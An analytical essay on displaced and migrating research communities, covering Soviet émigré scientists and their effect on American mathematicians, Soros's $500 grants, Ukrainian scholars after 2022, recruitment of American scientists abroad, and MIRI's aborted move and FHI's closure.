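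The borders had opened at the same time. Before then, Soviet authorities read letters going abroad, and scientists needed special permission to publish there. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by the economists Borjas and Doran, gives the example of Victor Kac, who defected in 1977. Kac and his former adviser, who was still in the Soviet Union, published joint work abroad without that permission by calling themselves Gatti and Viniberghi.

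### Who left and where they went

Shiltsev puts permanent emigration from Russia at 15,000 to 20,000 researchers. More than 40 percent went to Europe and around 30 percent to the United States, with smaller groups in Israel, Japan and elsewhere. That would mean about 4,500 to 6,000 people in the United States, but *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?* (Ganguli 2014) cites census estimates of close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers who moved there in the 1990s. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Ganguli has also called the published estimates "almost meaningless" because they vary so much.

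Publication records show more reliably who left, though they miss anyone who stopped publishing. Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, found 809 Russian scientists who had published in leading Soviet journals and then published from an American address between 1992 and 2002. Physicists made up 39 percent, life scientists 30 percent, chemists 16 percent and mathematicians 7 percent. The migrants tended to be younger and more productive than those who stayed, and were more likely to come from Moscow or to have already written with a foreign colleague.

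Foreign contacts mattered a great deal in particle physics. Shiltsev estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 specialists in particle and nuclear physics and related fields emigrated, or 5 to 7 percent of the world total. Soviet institutes had collaborated since the 1970s with laboratories such as CERN, near Geneva, and Fermilab, near Chicago. At least 14 of these institutes took part in Fermilab experiments between 1972 and 2017, and the one at Dubna, outside Moscow, took part in 28 experiments. Western physicists therefore knew from shared experiments whom they wanted to hire, much as early emigrants in the 1930s could vouch for their former colleagues.

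Shiltsev counts about three temporary visits abroad by physicists for every long-term move. Many physicists also took part in foreign experiments without emigrating. Eight large experiments of the 1990s and 2000s had 3,343 authors in total, of whom 82 worked at institutions in the former Soviet Union and 62 belonged to the diaspora.

The emigrants did well by American standards. Physicists from the former Soviet Union came to make up about 6 to 7 percent of the American Physical Society's new fellows in nuclear, particle and beam physics. This figure covers only the most successful and doesn't show how many others failed to find a lasting post.

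### What happened to American mathematicians

Borjas and Doran studied the same migration from the hosts' perspective. Using the American Mathematical Society's records, they identified 29,392 mathematicians who worked mainly in the United States before 1990. They also found 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated after the collapse, 336 of them to the United States.

Decades of isolation had led Soviet and American mathematicians to specialize in different fields. Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one. Few mathematicians choosing a field in the 1970s or 1980s expected that Soviets and Americans would soon apply for the same jobs. The overlap between an American's work and Soviet work was therefore largely accidental, which makes the episode a natural experiment.

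The economists measured overlap in three ways. One compares the share of papers that an American had written in each of 63 fields with the share that Soviet mathematicians had written in it:

Overlap = 1 − ½ × (sum over all fields of |American's share − Soviet share|)

Suppose there were only three fields, and Soviet papers were 60 percent differential equations, 30 percent probability and 10 percent statistics. If an American's papers were 20, 30 and 50 percent in those fields, the shares would differ by 40, 0 and 40 points. Half of the total is 40 points, or 0.4, and subtracting that from 1 gives an overlap of 0.6. The overlap would be 1 if the shares were identical and 0 if the American and Soviet papers had no field in common.

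Borjas and Doran then followed each American's output from 1978 to 2008. In simplified notation, they estimated:

Papers(i, t) = Person(i) + Year(t) + Experience(i, t) + θ × After(t) × Overlap(i) + error(i, t)

Here i is a mathematician and t is a year. Person(i) and Year(t) work like the department and year terms in Waldinger's equation, and Experience(i, t) accounts for the usual course of a career. After(t) is 1 from 1992 onward and 0 before. If θ is negative, mathematicians who worked on Soviet subjects fell behind their colleagues once the émigrés arrived.

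θ was negative on all three measures of overlap. On the measure based on the correlation between the two sets of shares, it was about −0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 fewer papers from 1992 to 2008. The average American mathematician published 6.8 papers in those years, so Borjas and Doran describe the loss as about a third. A typical mathematician lost far less than that, because 2.2 papers is the difference between no correlation and a perfect match, which hardly anyone had. The highest correlation among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63, and the average for Americans who supervised doctorates was 0.09.

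For the most exposed groups the loss was still large. The economists used career patterns from before 1992 to forecast how many papers Americans would have written each year from 1992 to 1999, and compared this with the actual number:

| Group | Forecast papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
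| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés in America | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The difference between the two totals is too small to distinguish from zero. Extending the comparison to 2008 shows slightly more papers than forecast, but this difference is also within the margin of error. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the ones that Americans no longer wrote.

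Young American mathematicians suffered most. Americans whose earlier work closely matched Soviet work became more likely to stop publishing, mainly if they were in the first ten years of their careers. Younger mathematicians were also about 10 percentage points more likely to change institutions if their department later hired an émigré, while older ones were unaffected.

Borjas and Doran also report that people who left a department that hired an émigré moved to places that had published 91 percent fewer papers. This figure needs caution because it does not adjust for where people started. Strong departments hired many of the émigrés, and almost anyone who leaves a strong department goes to a weaker one. Overlap with Soviet subjects clearly made people more likely to move, but its separate effect on the quality of their new institution was too uncertain to establish.

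After the influx, doctoral students with an émigré adviser published about 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but those whose American advisers worked on Soviet subjects published less than before. Only about 3 percent of students had an émigré adviser, so the economists roughly estimated that the losses outweighed the gains.

### Why more mathematicians did not mean more mathematics

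Suppose a department has one vacancy and two candidates, an émigré who would write three papers a year and a young American who would write two. If the department hires the émigré and the American takes a job with too much teaching to leave time for research, the country gets one more paper a year than if the department had hired the American. If there were a second research post and the department hired both, the country would get three more.

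American mathematics departments added few posts in the early 1990s. Full-time faculty in departments that awarded mathematics doctorates rose only from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 in 1994–95, and the number fell in the 82 leading departments. Citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 percent of newly hired faculty in 1991–92. Unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 percent in 1991. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and Harvard's president asked 54 foundations to help pay for Soviet mathematicians to join American departments, and all of them refused.

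Journal space is also limited. If the journals in a field print 100 papers a year and newcomers write 12 of them, 88 are left for everyone else. Leading mathematicians can also read only so much new work, so a decent paper may go unnoticed when better ones arrive. *Cognitive Mobility*, by Borjas and Doran, found that some Americans avoided the competition by moving out of fields that had received many émigrés.

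Comparing countries helps to separate the effects of competition for jobs from those of competition for journal space. Japan and India received only seven and eight émigrés, so mathematicians there could face Soviet competition for journal space but hardly any for jobs. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés had arrived, and also where mathematicians shared their journals more with the rest of the world. Both kinds of competition therefore seem to matter, although ten countries is a small sample and the pattern is weaker across all 26 countries in the study.

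The 122 Soviet mathematicians who settled in Israel equalled 12 percent of its existing mathematical community, compared with 1.5 percent in the United States. The estimated effect of their arrival on Israeli mathematicians who worked on subjects that Soviet mathematicians specialized in was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

By contrast, Moser and colleagues found that new inventors joined the American chemical fields that refugees from Nazi Germany entered, and that patenting in those fields grew. The number of patents is not fixed, and chemical firms could hire more people when research was profitable, whereas mathematics departments usually had to wait for a vacancy.

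The émigrés in America were nonetheless productive, publishing an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, four times as many as their average American counterpart. This comparison somewhat overstates their productivity, because the economists could count only émigrés who published after 1992, which leaves out anyone who emigrated and left research.

### Whether Soviet ideas spread

Americans had often overlooked Soviet work even when they could read it. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had found an unexpected boundary to a belt of radiation around the Earth. Soviet rockets had discovered the belt in 1959, and English translations of the results had appeared in 1960 and 1961.

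Through personal contact, American scientists could quickly learn about Soviet work they had not known of. A problem had stumped Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, for 20 years, and he had asked everyone in America who might help. He then asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

In the 2012 draft, Ganguli tested whether this happened more widely by matching 1,224 papers from 1980 to 1990 whose authors later moved to America with 1,224 similar papers whose authors didn't. The two sets had the same mix of fields and almost the same number of American citations before the move. Ganguli then counted new American citations, leaving out those by the migrants themselves or by anyone writing with a Russian co-author.

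After the move, the migrants' old papers gained about 0.03 more citations a year than the matched papers, or roughly one extra citation a year for every 33 papers. The increase began about two years after the move and faded within a few more. It was clearest in the life sciences and chemistry, and close to zero in physics, where Russian institutes had early internet access and may have relied less on migrants to make their work known abroad. *Immigration and Ideas* (Ganguli, 2015), the published article, confirms the increase and the differences between fields.

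Ganguli (2014) found that citations rose most for important papers and for those Americans could already obtain. The migrants seem to have helped more by telling new colleagues which papers were worth reading than by bringing unknown ones.

Soviet mathematics also spread abroad without the mathematicians themselves moving. Borjas and Doran found that the share of American mathematicians' citations going to Soviet work roughly tripled after 1990. The share going to Soviet papers written before the collapse rose about 40 percent above its earlier trend. Letters, visits and conferences probably explain much of this increase, since most Soviet mathematicians never emigrated.

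### Five hundred dollars to stay

In December 1992 George Soros announced $100 million over two years for scientists in the former Soviet Union, and set up the International Science Foundation to distribute it. Its first programme paid scientists $500 each, about a year's salary. A chemist wrote to thank Soros for "a possibility to survive at least during a year in science".

Soros wanted the money to go out fast, so the foundation skipped the usual review. Applicants needed three papers in approved journals since 1988. They also had to declare that they had earned less than $1,000 in 1992, had worked abroad for no more than three months that year, and intended to spend most of 1993 on research. Nobody checked these declarations afterwards. The first payments came four months after the programme was announced.

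The three-paper rule let Ganguli estimate the effect of the money by comparing scientists who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed, since their careers had looked much alike up to then. For example, if two physicists in Moscow each published two papers in 1992, one with an earlier paper from 1988 would qualify, but one whose earlier paper came out in 1987 would not, because that paper was too old to count.

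The rule didn't sort people perfectly, because many who qualified never applied and some records were hard to match. Just below the line 11 percent appear to have received a grant, and just above it 26 percent. Crossing the line therefore changed the outcome for only about 15 in every 100 scientists, and the whole jump in publications has to come from them. In the 2011 draft's graphs the jump is about 0.4 papers per scientist from 1994 to 1997:

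effect of a grant = 0.4 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.7 extra papers

Ganguli's full estimate, which also adjusts for career length, is that a grant led to 1.9 additional papers. Scientists just below the eligibility cutoff published 1.7 papers in those years, so a grant more than doubled output. As with the estimates for the refugee chemists, the baseline is small, so any error is magnified in the proportional increase. A check using a made-up cutoff of four papers found no jump, as expected.

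The grants also kept people in science. Half of the scientists just below the cutoff for a grant were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and receiving one raised that share by about 41 percentage points. The effect was mainly among scientists outside Moscow, who had fewer well-paid alternatives and fewer other funders. Ganguli calculates that the foundation spent about $100 for each additional paper.

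The evidence on emigration is weaker. Ganguli found that grants had no clear effect on it overall, but in Moscow a grant appeared to cut emigration by 32 percentage points among those who stayed in research. A fall of that size is hard to believe, because only about 10 percent of scientists just below the grant cutoff emigrated in the whole sample. The abstract of the 2017 article doesn't mention emigration.

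The foundation's second grant had a different result. It gave about 2,000 top scientists $1,000 each to divide among their research teams. These scientists then published about 8 percent more than similar scientists without the grant, but were also nearly 6 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Having a working team may have kept them productive enough to attract an offer from abroad.

### Adding posts or paying people to stay

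Anyone planning to relocate a research community should ask whether the host will add posts for it. If it doesn't, each newcomer who gets a good post may push a local researcher, probably a young one, into a weaker job or out of research. The committees of the 1930s at least tried to pay for extra posts, though some of the scarcity returned whenever their grants ran out. American mathematics took in excellent people in the 1990s, but the field hardly grew.

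The same money might preserve more research if it supported people where they already are. At $500 each, 26,000 grants cost about $13 million. One American professor's salary would have paid for dozens of these grants, and the recipients did not displace anyone abroad.

That bargain depended on unusual conditions. A dollar bought a great deal in Russia in 1993, the institutes still existed, and poverty threatened most scientists much more than persecution did. The best evidence also concerns people with two or three qualifying papers in about five years, fewer than the typical scientist in Ganguli's data had. It doesn't show what would have kept the leading scientists, who had the best offers abroad and for whom $500 was probably far too little. In Germany, the loss of such scientists did the most lasting harm to departments.

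### The four dates after the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. A few scientists already had posts abroad, including Reshetikhin, who worked at Harvard from 1989. Many more moved abroad during the early 1990s, and arrivals in Ganguli's American sample peaked in 1995. Scientists who stayed in the former Soviet Union kept their workplaces, and the first emergency grants reached them in 1993.

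The émigrés mostly joined existing departments and experiments, so they had no first seminar of their own to put a date on. They were supervising American doctorates during the 1990s, but the records do not show when the first of their students took up a post. Between 1994 and 1997, the grants had a visible effect on publications by scientists who stayed. In Russia, Dezhina and Graham saw possible signs of recovery only between 1999 and 2001, about eight to ten years after the break.

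## Ukrainian and American scientists on the move since 2022

Ukraine's scientists, like Russia's, went through the collapse of the 1990s. Hladchenko (2026), in *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility*, cites official figures showing that the number of scholars in the country fell from 313,079 in 1990 to 82,032 in 2012. Some emigrated, and others changed profession. Russia then invaded in 2014 and, on a far larger scale, on 24 February 2022. In 2025 the American government began cancelling research grants and shrinking its science agencies, and foreign universities started recruiting American scientists.

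The Ukrainian and American displacements have little in common. By September 2024 the war had killed 146 Ukrainian scholars, some as soldiers and others in missile attacks. Martial law prevents most men between 18 and 60 from leaving Ukraine freely. An American who loses a grant can apply for another, change jobs or wait for the next budget.

### Counting Ukrainian scholars abroad

In 2024 Ukraine's government counted 5,542 scholars who had gone abroad because of the war, or 6.3 percent of the total. Another 4,887 had fled to other parts of the country, and 1,518 had joined the army.

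Publication databases can show where people went, because researchers list their institution on each paper. If someone's papers list Kharkiv until 2021 and Leipzig in 2023, that person has probably moved. Hladchenko used Scopus, a large commercial database, and found 618 scholars who moved abroad in 2020–21 and 782 in 2022–23. That is a rise of 27 percent, but 782 is only about a seventh of the government's count.

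Before the full-scale invasion, Russia was the most common destination for researchers from Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, and 34 went there in two years. In 2022–23, 19 went to Russia, compared with 28 to Germany, 23 to China and 21 to Poland. University staff went mostly to Poland and Germany. Many of those who chose Poland were women with children who wanted to stay near relatives still in Ukraine, and many already knew Polish colleagues.

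Some apparent moves to Russia may be clerical errors. Scopus listed a medical university in Kharkiv as Russian, although Russia never occupied the city, and wrongly placed a few Ukrainians in Mozambique and Vietnam. Hladchenko checked doubtful cases against the original articles and left out institutions in occupied territory.

In *Frontlines and faultlines*, Ding (2026) used OpenAlex, a free database that covers more regional journals. Ding also applied a stricter test, counting scholars as departed only if they had dropped every Ukrainian affiliation and not returned by the end of 2023. Even so, Ding found more than 1,600 departures in 2023 alone, twice what Hladchenko found in two years. Both studies show that departures rose after the invasion, but their counts differ widely.

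Ding's figure is also hard to interpret. The study's written definition of a departed scholar is someone who has listed only foreign institutions since 2014. This would exclude a physicist who published from Kyiv in 2018 and from Berlin in 2023, although one would expect that record from someone who fled in 2022.

Ding also fitted a trend line with a break in 2022 and concluded that departures jumped and then accelerated. This is the weakest part of the study because the data include only two years after the break. The model estimates two parameters for those years, a jump and a new slope, so it would have fit any two counts perfectly. The estimated slope adds about 2,900 departures a year, which is inconsistent with a total of about 1,600 in 2023.

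### The scholars who stayed

Between 2021 and 2023, the number of scholars publishing from Ukraine with no foreign affiliation fell by 13,000. Ding had already excluded emigrants who published from their new institutions, so they can't explain the drop. Most of it should reflect people who published less often or not at all, which is plausible given the power cuts, damaged laboratories and colleagues at the front.

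But the same count for Russia fell by more than 60,000. The declines equal about 7 percent of all scholars in the Russian dataset and 6 percent in the Ukrainian one. Sanctions hurt Russian science, but one would still expect Ukraine, the country under bombardment, to have lost a larger share. Incomplete records for the latest years may explain part of both declines. Retirement must also explain some of each, since Ding followed only people who had published before 2014.

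That restriction also leaves out Ukrainians who began publishing after 2014, so Ding's figures provide almost no information about the generation that would have to rebuild the country's science.

Scholars' research subjects also changed. Those who stayed published more on economic recovery, education and sustainable development, and less in some branches of physics that need equipment. Those who left published more in particle physics, where large international teams could absorb them, and much less in several areas of medicine, probably because they had lost access to patients and clinics. Scientists whose laboratories burned down faced a similar problem.

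Scholars who remained in Ukraine became better connected to Western and Northern Europe, whose share of their international collaborations rose from 19 percent in 2021 to 31 percent in 2023. Hladchenko also found that the number of scholars working only in Ukraine who had an article among the world's 10 percent most cited rose slightly. But scholars with such articles were overrepresented among those who left, and their share of the people who moved abroad from universities rose from 10 to 20 percent.

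Databases of this kind don't capture researchers who have stopped publishing, whether they fled or stayed. A historian who teaches Kharkiv students online from Warsaw, and still gives Kharkiv as her address, looks as if she never left. Double affiliations can cause the opposite error, making someone who stayed look as if they had left. They became more common at the Academy of Sciences after the invasion, and a foreign address beside a Ukrainian one can mean a new job abroad, a short visit or a remote fellowship.

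### Hosted without being hired

Governments, universities and foundations responded to the invasion of Ukraine mainly with fellowships, often for a year or two. The US National Academies of Sciences, the European Commission and Germany's Humboldt Foundation all ran such programmes. Fellows usually join an existing research group, as many refugee scientists did in the 1930s.

Hladchenko cites Beaney's 2024 doctoral thesis on displaced academics in British universities, "Not hired, but hosted". Like other research on Britain and Germany, the thesis describes many short fellowships and few permanent posts. Fellows can have an office, a library card and colleagues but still be applying for their next position within months of arriving.

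Ding's data on authorship fit this description. In many fields, a paper's first author did most of the work and the last leads the group. After Ukrainian scientists moved to Germany, Britain, Poland, the United States and most other large host countries, they appeared more often in the middle of the list, as contributors to other people's projects.

In Armenia and Slovenia, by contrast, they became first and last authors fairly quickly. Ding suggests that small research communities may have fewer barriers to leadership. The numbers there may also be so small that a few successful people produced the pattern.

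### What American scientists say they will do

In March 2025, three quarters of about 1,600 respondents to a poll by the journal Nature were considering leaving the United States, according to Eos' *Majority of Polled Scientists Considering Leaving United States, Signaling Brain Drain*. People considering leaving were probably more likely to respond.

In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) asked young biomedical scientists how likely they were to stay in the United States and how they had felt six months earlier. The share likely to stay fell by 21 percentage points, though this comparison relies on people's memory of how they felt before the cuts. The economists started from a better sample than Nature did, because they wrote to people who had already taken part in a study of laboratory management. But they contacted more than 13,000 people, according to the Harvard Gazette's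 *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), and only 916, or about 7 percent, answered.

Fewer people act on such thoughts. The Association of American Universities (AAU) reports that scientists in the United States sent 32 percent more applications for jobs abroad through Nature's jobs board in early 2025 than a year earlier. In a survey of early-career physician-scientists described in CIDRAP's *Survey*, 43.9 percent had considered moving abroad for better working conditions, but only 10.4 percent had heard from an institution in another country.

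Job losses are also a poor guide to emigration. *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad* (Scoles, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics had left or lost federal jobs by early 2026. Most of them probably stayed in the country. An analysis by the journal Science, which appears in *10,000 scientists gone* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026), found that retirement and resignation were the most common reasons for leaving at most agencies, though buyout offers and fear of dismissal influenced many of those decisions.

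### Applications and arrivals

France's Aix-Marseille University was among the first to offer places. In March 2025 it launched Safe Place for Science, which had €15 million for about 15 researchers over three years, according to 404 Media's *French University to Fund American Scientists Who Fear Trump Censorship*. Kyriakides (2025), in *'Science refugees'*, reported that the first eight arrived in Marseille that June. Not all of them had started work, since Goury-Laffont (2025), in *The first American ‘scientific refugees’ arrive in France*, described them as still in the final stage of joining.

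By January 2026, Aix-Marseille University had received 600 applications and was taking in 31 people. Its president, Eric Berton, said in the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *First international researchers hosted at Aix-Marseille University* (2026) that Safe Place for Science paid for 20 of them and the national programme, Choose France for Science, paid for the other 11. The 31 are about 5 percent of the applications, close to the share of applicants that the Emergency Committee in New York helped in the 1930s.

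The national programme has a budget of €100 million. According to the ministry's *The Choose France for Science initiative* (2026), the state pays half the cost of each project, up to €2.5 million. The programme's *Profile of the first 46 recipients* (2026) shows that 41 came from the United States. The head of the agency Campus France told The PIE News (2026) that around 60 researchers had by June moved their work from the United States to France under the programme.

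The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research, offers larger and more competitive grants. Since 2025, applicants from outside Europe have been able to request up to €2 million extra to set up a laboratory or team. Science|Business' *The European Research Council has received almost 350 proposals from US-based scientists* counts 347 proposals from the United States in the last three main competitions, up from 158 in the previous set. US proposals were still only about 3 percent of the total.

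The ERC (2026) announced its Advanced Grants for senior researchers in June 2026 and its Starting Grants for younger ones in September. Applicants based in the United States won 29 of these grants. About 10 percent of them succeeded, roughly the same rate as other applicants.

| Programme | Budget | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aix-Marseille University | €15 million at first, plus national money | 600 | 31 places by January 2026 |
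| Choose France for Science | €100 million | 119 complete, more than 2,000 begun | 46 selected by January 2026; about 60 moved by June |
| ERC Advanced Grants | €838 million for all winners | 114 from the United States | 9 winners based there |
| ERC Starting Grants | €705 million for all winners | 169 from the United States | 20 winners based there |

Adding up the last column would count some people twice, because 11 of those in Marseille have Choose France money. ERC winners may also not have moved yet. Even without correcting for either problem, the programmes in the table account for only around a hundred people.

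Times Higher Education's *US representation almost doubles among ERC team grant winners* (2025) reports a rise from 12 to 21, but these winners did not necessarily move. The grants pay for international teams, whose American members can stay at home.

Other programmes have published budgets but are harder to judge by their hires. Canada is spending more than $1 billion to attract foreign scientists and bring Canadians home. Agence Europe's *‘Choose Europe for Science’ initiative* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the European Commission chose 16 projects for a €20 million pilot under the initiative. The projects' universities and other organisations will use the money to recruit postdoctoral researchers.

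The evidence from Britain is mostly about individuals. *After Trump's reelection, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K* (Hamilton, 2026) follows Tamara Swaab, Ron Mangun and Megan Peters, who are taking posts at British universities. Christine Stawitz left the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration for the University of Birmingham after managers asked her to remove references to climate change from websites.

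Nobody has a national total of researchers who have left the United States, and the Associated Press wrote in October that there was no way to quantify the overall change (*‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’*, Fortune, 2026). AAU reported that a coalition of American business groups found more than half of the states had lost researchers to foreign recruitment, but one departure from each of 26 states could produce that result. ITIF (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 researchers with federal health funding, 13 percent of whom said their laboratories had lost people to other countries. If all 1,000 laboratories had eight members and 130 of them lost one each, fewer than 2 percent of the members would have left.

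The best evidence of a larger movement comes from physics. Mulvey (2026), in *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US*, used data on where new graduates lived the winter after finishing. The share of non-US citizens living outside the US rose from 16 to 29 percent in one year. The increase among all new physics PhDs was the largest in 30 years. These graduates had actually moved, and hardly any of them would be included in a count of professors recruited to Marseille.

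Some of the scientists who left the United States in 2026 would have left even without the cuts. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Gross, 2025), which uses data going back to 1980, found that 25 percent of American-trained PhDs who remained active in science left the country within 15 years. *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (Times Higher Education, 2026) notes that Chinese academics have also been returning home in growing numbers since the 2010s.

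### Between wanting to leave and leaving

Some of the gap between the polls and the arrivals comes from a shortage of places. Aix-Marseille had about 19 applications for each person it took. At Choose France, however, most people dropped out before submitting their applications. *The Choose France for Science programme* (2026), published by the ministry, reports that more than 2,000 applications were begun but only 119 were submitted. Applicants had to agree on a project and terms with a French institution, so many may have failed to find a host, and others may only have been curious.

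People also have reasons to stay. One graduate student had lost her stipend and her mentors were urging her to leave, but she told Nature, "This is my home—I really love my country". Courts and Congress have blocked or reversed some of the cuts, which gives others a reason to wait. Established scientists can still rely on their reputations when competing for the remaining grants.

The foreign offers can be a reason for caution. Berton said that the contracts in Marseille would last three years, "and then we will see how they are sustained". A tenured professor who accepted one would give up a permanent post. Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist, had several reasons to move from California to the University of Helsinki with her husband and daughter. Her colleagues' grants kept getting postponed or cancelled, and she worried about gun violence in schools.

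The polls suggest that young scientists are the most eager to leave, but Berton described the typical recruit as an established professor of about 50. The grant rules of the 1930s also favoured established academics. Berton expects each professor to bring or attract postdocs and doctoral students, which would help younger scientists, but he was speaking in the programme's first year.

A hundred departures could still badly hurt particular departments. Tobin Smith of AAU told the Associated Press that almost any university's head of research could name one or two top professors who had left. If they are the kind of star scientist whose loss hurt German departments for decades, most of the damage would not show up in a national count. The United States still keeps some of the benefit when a scientist leaves. Gross found that the US share of patent citations to an American-trained scientist's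 work fell from 70 to 50 percent after a move abroad.

### The four dates so far

| | Ukrainian scholars abroad | American scientists abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Break or arrival | Full-scale invasion, February 2022 | Cuts from early 2025 |
| First paid posts and workplace | 2022, mostly on temporary fellowships | From mid-2025, on three-year contracts in Marseille |
| First regular seminar or notable result | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
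| First locally trained researcher in a post | Not yet clear | Too early |

The second date is provisional for both groups because many of the posts are temporary. There may never be a distinct third date, as with the Soviet émigrés who joined existing departments. Both databases also stop at the end of 2023, too soon to show what many of the Ukrainians achieved abroad.

A doctoral student who started with one of the Marseille professors in autumn 2025 could finish in about 2028, the year the first professors' contracts run out.

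## AI safety's own record: a refused move, a closure and a new institute

AI safety researchers have also planned moves, lost institutions and founded new ones, mostly since 2020. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, considered leaving the San Francisco Bay Area but stayed. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, closed in 2024 after more than three years of restrictions on hiring. The British government set up an institute in London that grew to more than 100 technical staff within about three years.

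Only the Oxford researchers were a displaced community, because they lost their workplace together. MIRI's staff could stay where they were, and the London institute's staff chose to join it. But all three cases involve the same small field and some of the same people.

### MIRI looks for a new home

MIRI had to try new ways of working during the pandemic, and its leaders began to wonder whether Berkeley was still the best base. The rationalist community, a social movement devoted to clear reasoning, was asking the same question. Many of its members worry about risks from AI, and MIRI recruits among them. Some people wanted cheaper housing or fewer wildfires, and others feared political unrest in the United States.

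By late 2020 MIRI's main candidates for a new location were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire, within a couple of hours' drive of Boston. One staff member, speaking personally, thought MIRI was underestimating how hard it would be for other people to follow. This person and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could name only five who might move to New Hampshire.

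The same staff member estimated that the Bay Area community had at least 400 members. About 38 shared houses with five residents each housed 190 people, and perhaps half the community lived in such houses, for a total of 380. That figure was probably too low, since nearly 300 people had bought tickets to one winter celebration in 2019. If the housemates knew almost everyone in the community, five people would be little more than 1 percent of the people they knew.

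That is a guess about the plans of people who mostly didn't work for MIRI. Their answers also depended on one another, since someone who wouldn't move to New Hampshire for one employer might go if fifty friends were going. Still, the guess shows that MIRI could have moved its own staff and left behind most of the people they talked to, lived with and hoped to hire.

The staff member recommended staying in the Bay Area, despite disliking it more than most people there did. They recommended Boston if the community had to leave California, and Oxford if it had to leave the country.

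A former MIRI employee was less sure that one big hub was best. They thought having every organisation in the same place helped people get work done, but a healthy group near every major university would help the field recruit. They also worried that if the Bay Area slowly became more hostile, the community would regret missing an obvious chance to move together.

### Bellingham and Peekskill

In 2021 MIRI asked publicly for advice. It wanted a quiet place, close to nature, where researchers could think unusually clearly, with buildings for sale and room to put up more. After hundreds of hours of searching, it had about 30 promising areas and two properties that looked good as campuses:

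| | Bellingham, Washington | Peekskill, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 90,000 | 24,000 |
| Nearest large American city | Seattle, 80 to 120 minutes by road | New York, 65 to 75 minutes by train |
| Main attractions | A forest site beside a lively town; homes at about 40 percent of Berkeley's price per square foot | Access to New York; buildings that needed less construction |
| Main drawbacks | Few professional jobs; cloudy, rainy winters | Fewer shops and restaurants; higher state taxes |

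MIRI put the chance of moving to one of these two areas, or somewhere similar, at about 50 percent. Otherwise, it expected to give up on a campus and rent or buy offices in a city such as Reno.

An employee of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research, objected in a personal capacity that both towns were too far from major cities, which could seriously hamper hiring. People with working partners would be the most reluctant to come, because a couple can find two jobs much more easily in a large metropolitan area. This objection is worth taking seriously because poorer hiring held back German departments for decades after 1933.

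Other people questioned the travel times. The train from Peekskill to Grand Central took about an hour, but someone who had lived in the region estimated at least an hour and a half to two hours door to door. One person who expected to join the move had severe seasonal depression and estimated about a 40 percent chance of leaving within a year or two if MIRI moved near Seattle. This person had mostly kept quiet until then to avoid complicating the decision. Planners who count only open objections will miss cases like this.

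MIRI eventually decided to stay unless a new reason to move came up. The main reason it gave was that a strategy review in December 2020 had left it unsure what kind of organisation it would be in two or five years, and it didn't want to take on something as demanding as a move based on a guess. It also said that the case against its favourite places had grown stronger. It planned to put less emphasis on working in Berkeley, and expected some staff to live elsewhere.

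MIRI's decision is therefore weaker evidence for keeping researchers in one hub than it first appears. The objections about hiring were plausible, but nobody tested them. An organisation with a settled ten-year plan might have moved to one of the same two towns. MIRI also had the option of staying where it was, which most displaced scientists lacked.

Oxford had seemed the best refuge abroad largely because FHI had kept a stable community there for many years. But around the time the staff member recommended Oxford, the university was freezing FHI's hiring.

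### How FHI grew and stalled

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur. Its researchers studied threats to humanity's survival and other large questions about the future. At first it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. One of them, Anders Sandberg, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that they sometimes had to work on less relevant subjects to pay the bills.

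Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI far more capable than people, brought FHI much more money. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, with desks wherever they would fit.

By then FHI no longer lacked money, but it couldn't use much of what it had to hire people. According to Sandberg, a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped hiring for FHI. The Soviet scientists of the 1990s were in a different position, since they had institutes but no money.

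The decline took more than three years:

- Late 2020: FHI's staff learned that they could no longer hire. The faculty also stopped them from raising funds. It later allowed occasional exceptions to the hiring freeze.
- 2021: FHI's largest team, which studied how to govern AI, left the university and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).
- August 2021: Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned.
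- June 2022: The number of staff was back to its 2017 level.
- January to August 2023: The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996.
- Late 2023: The faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.
- 16 April 2024: The institute closed.

### The quarrel with the faculty

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute complained of "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails, even after the funder and the University of Oxford had both approved it. The faculty's rules also made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines, or anyone without a conventional academic career.

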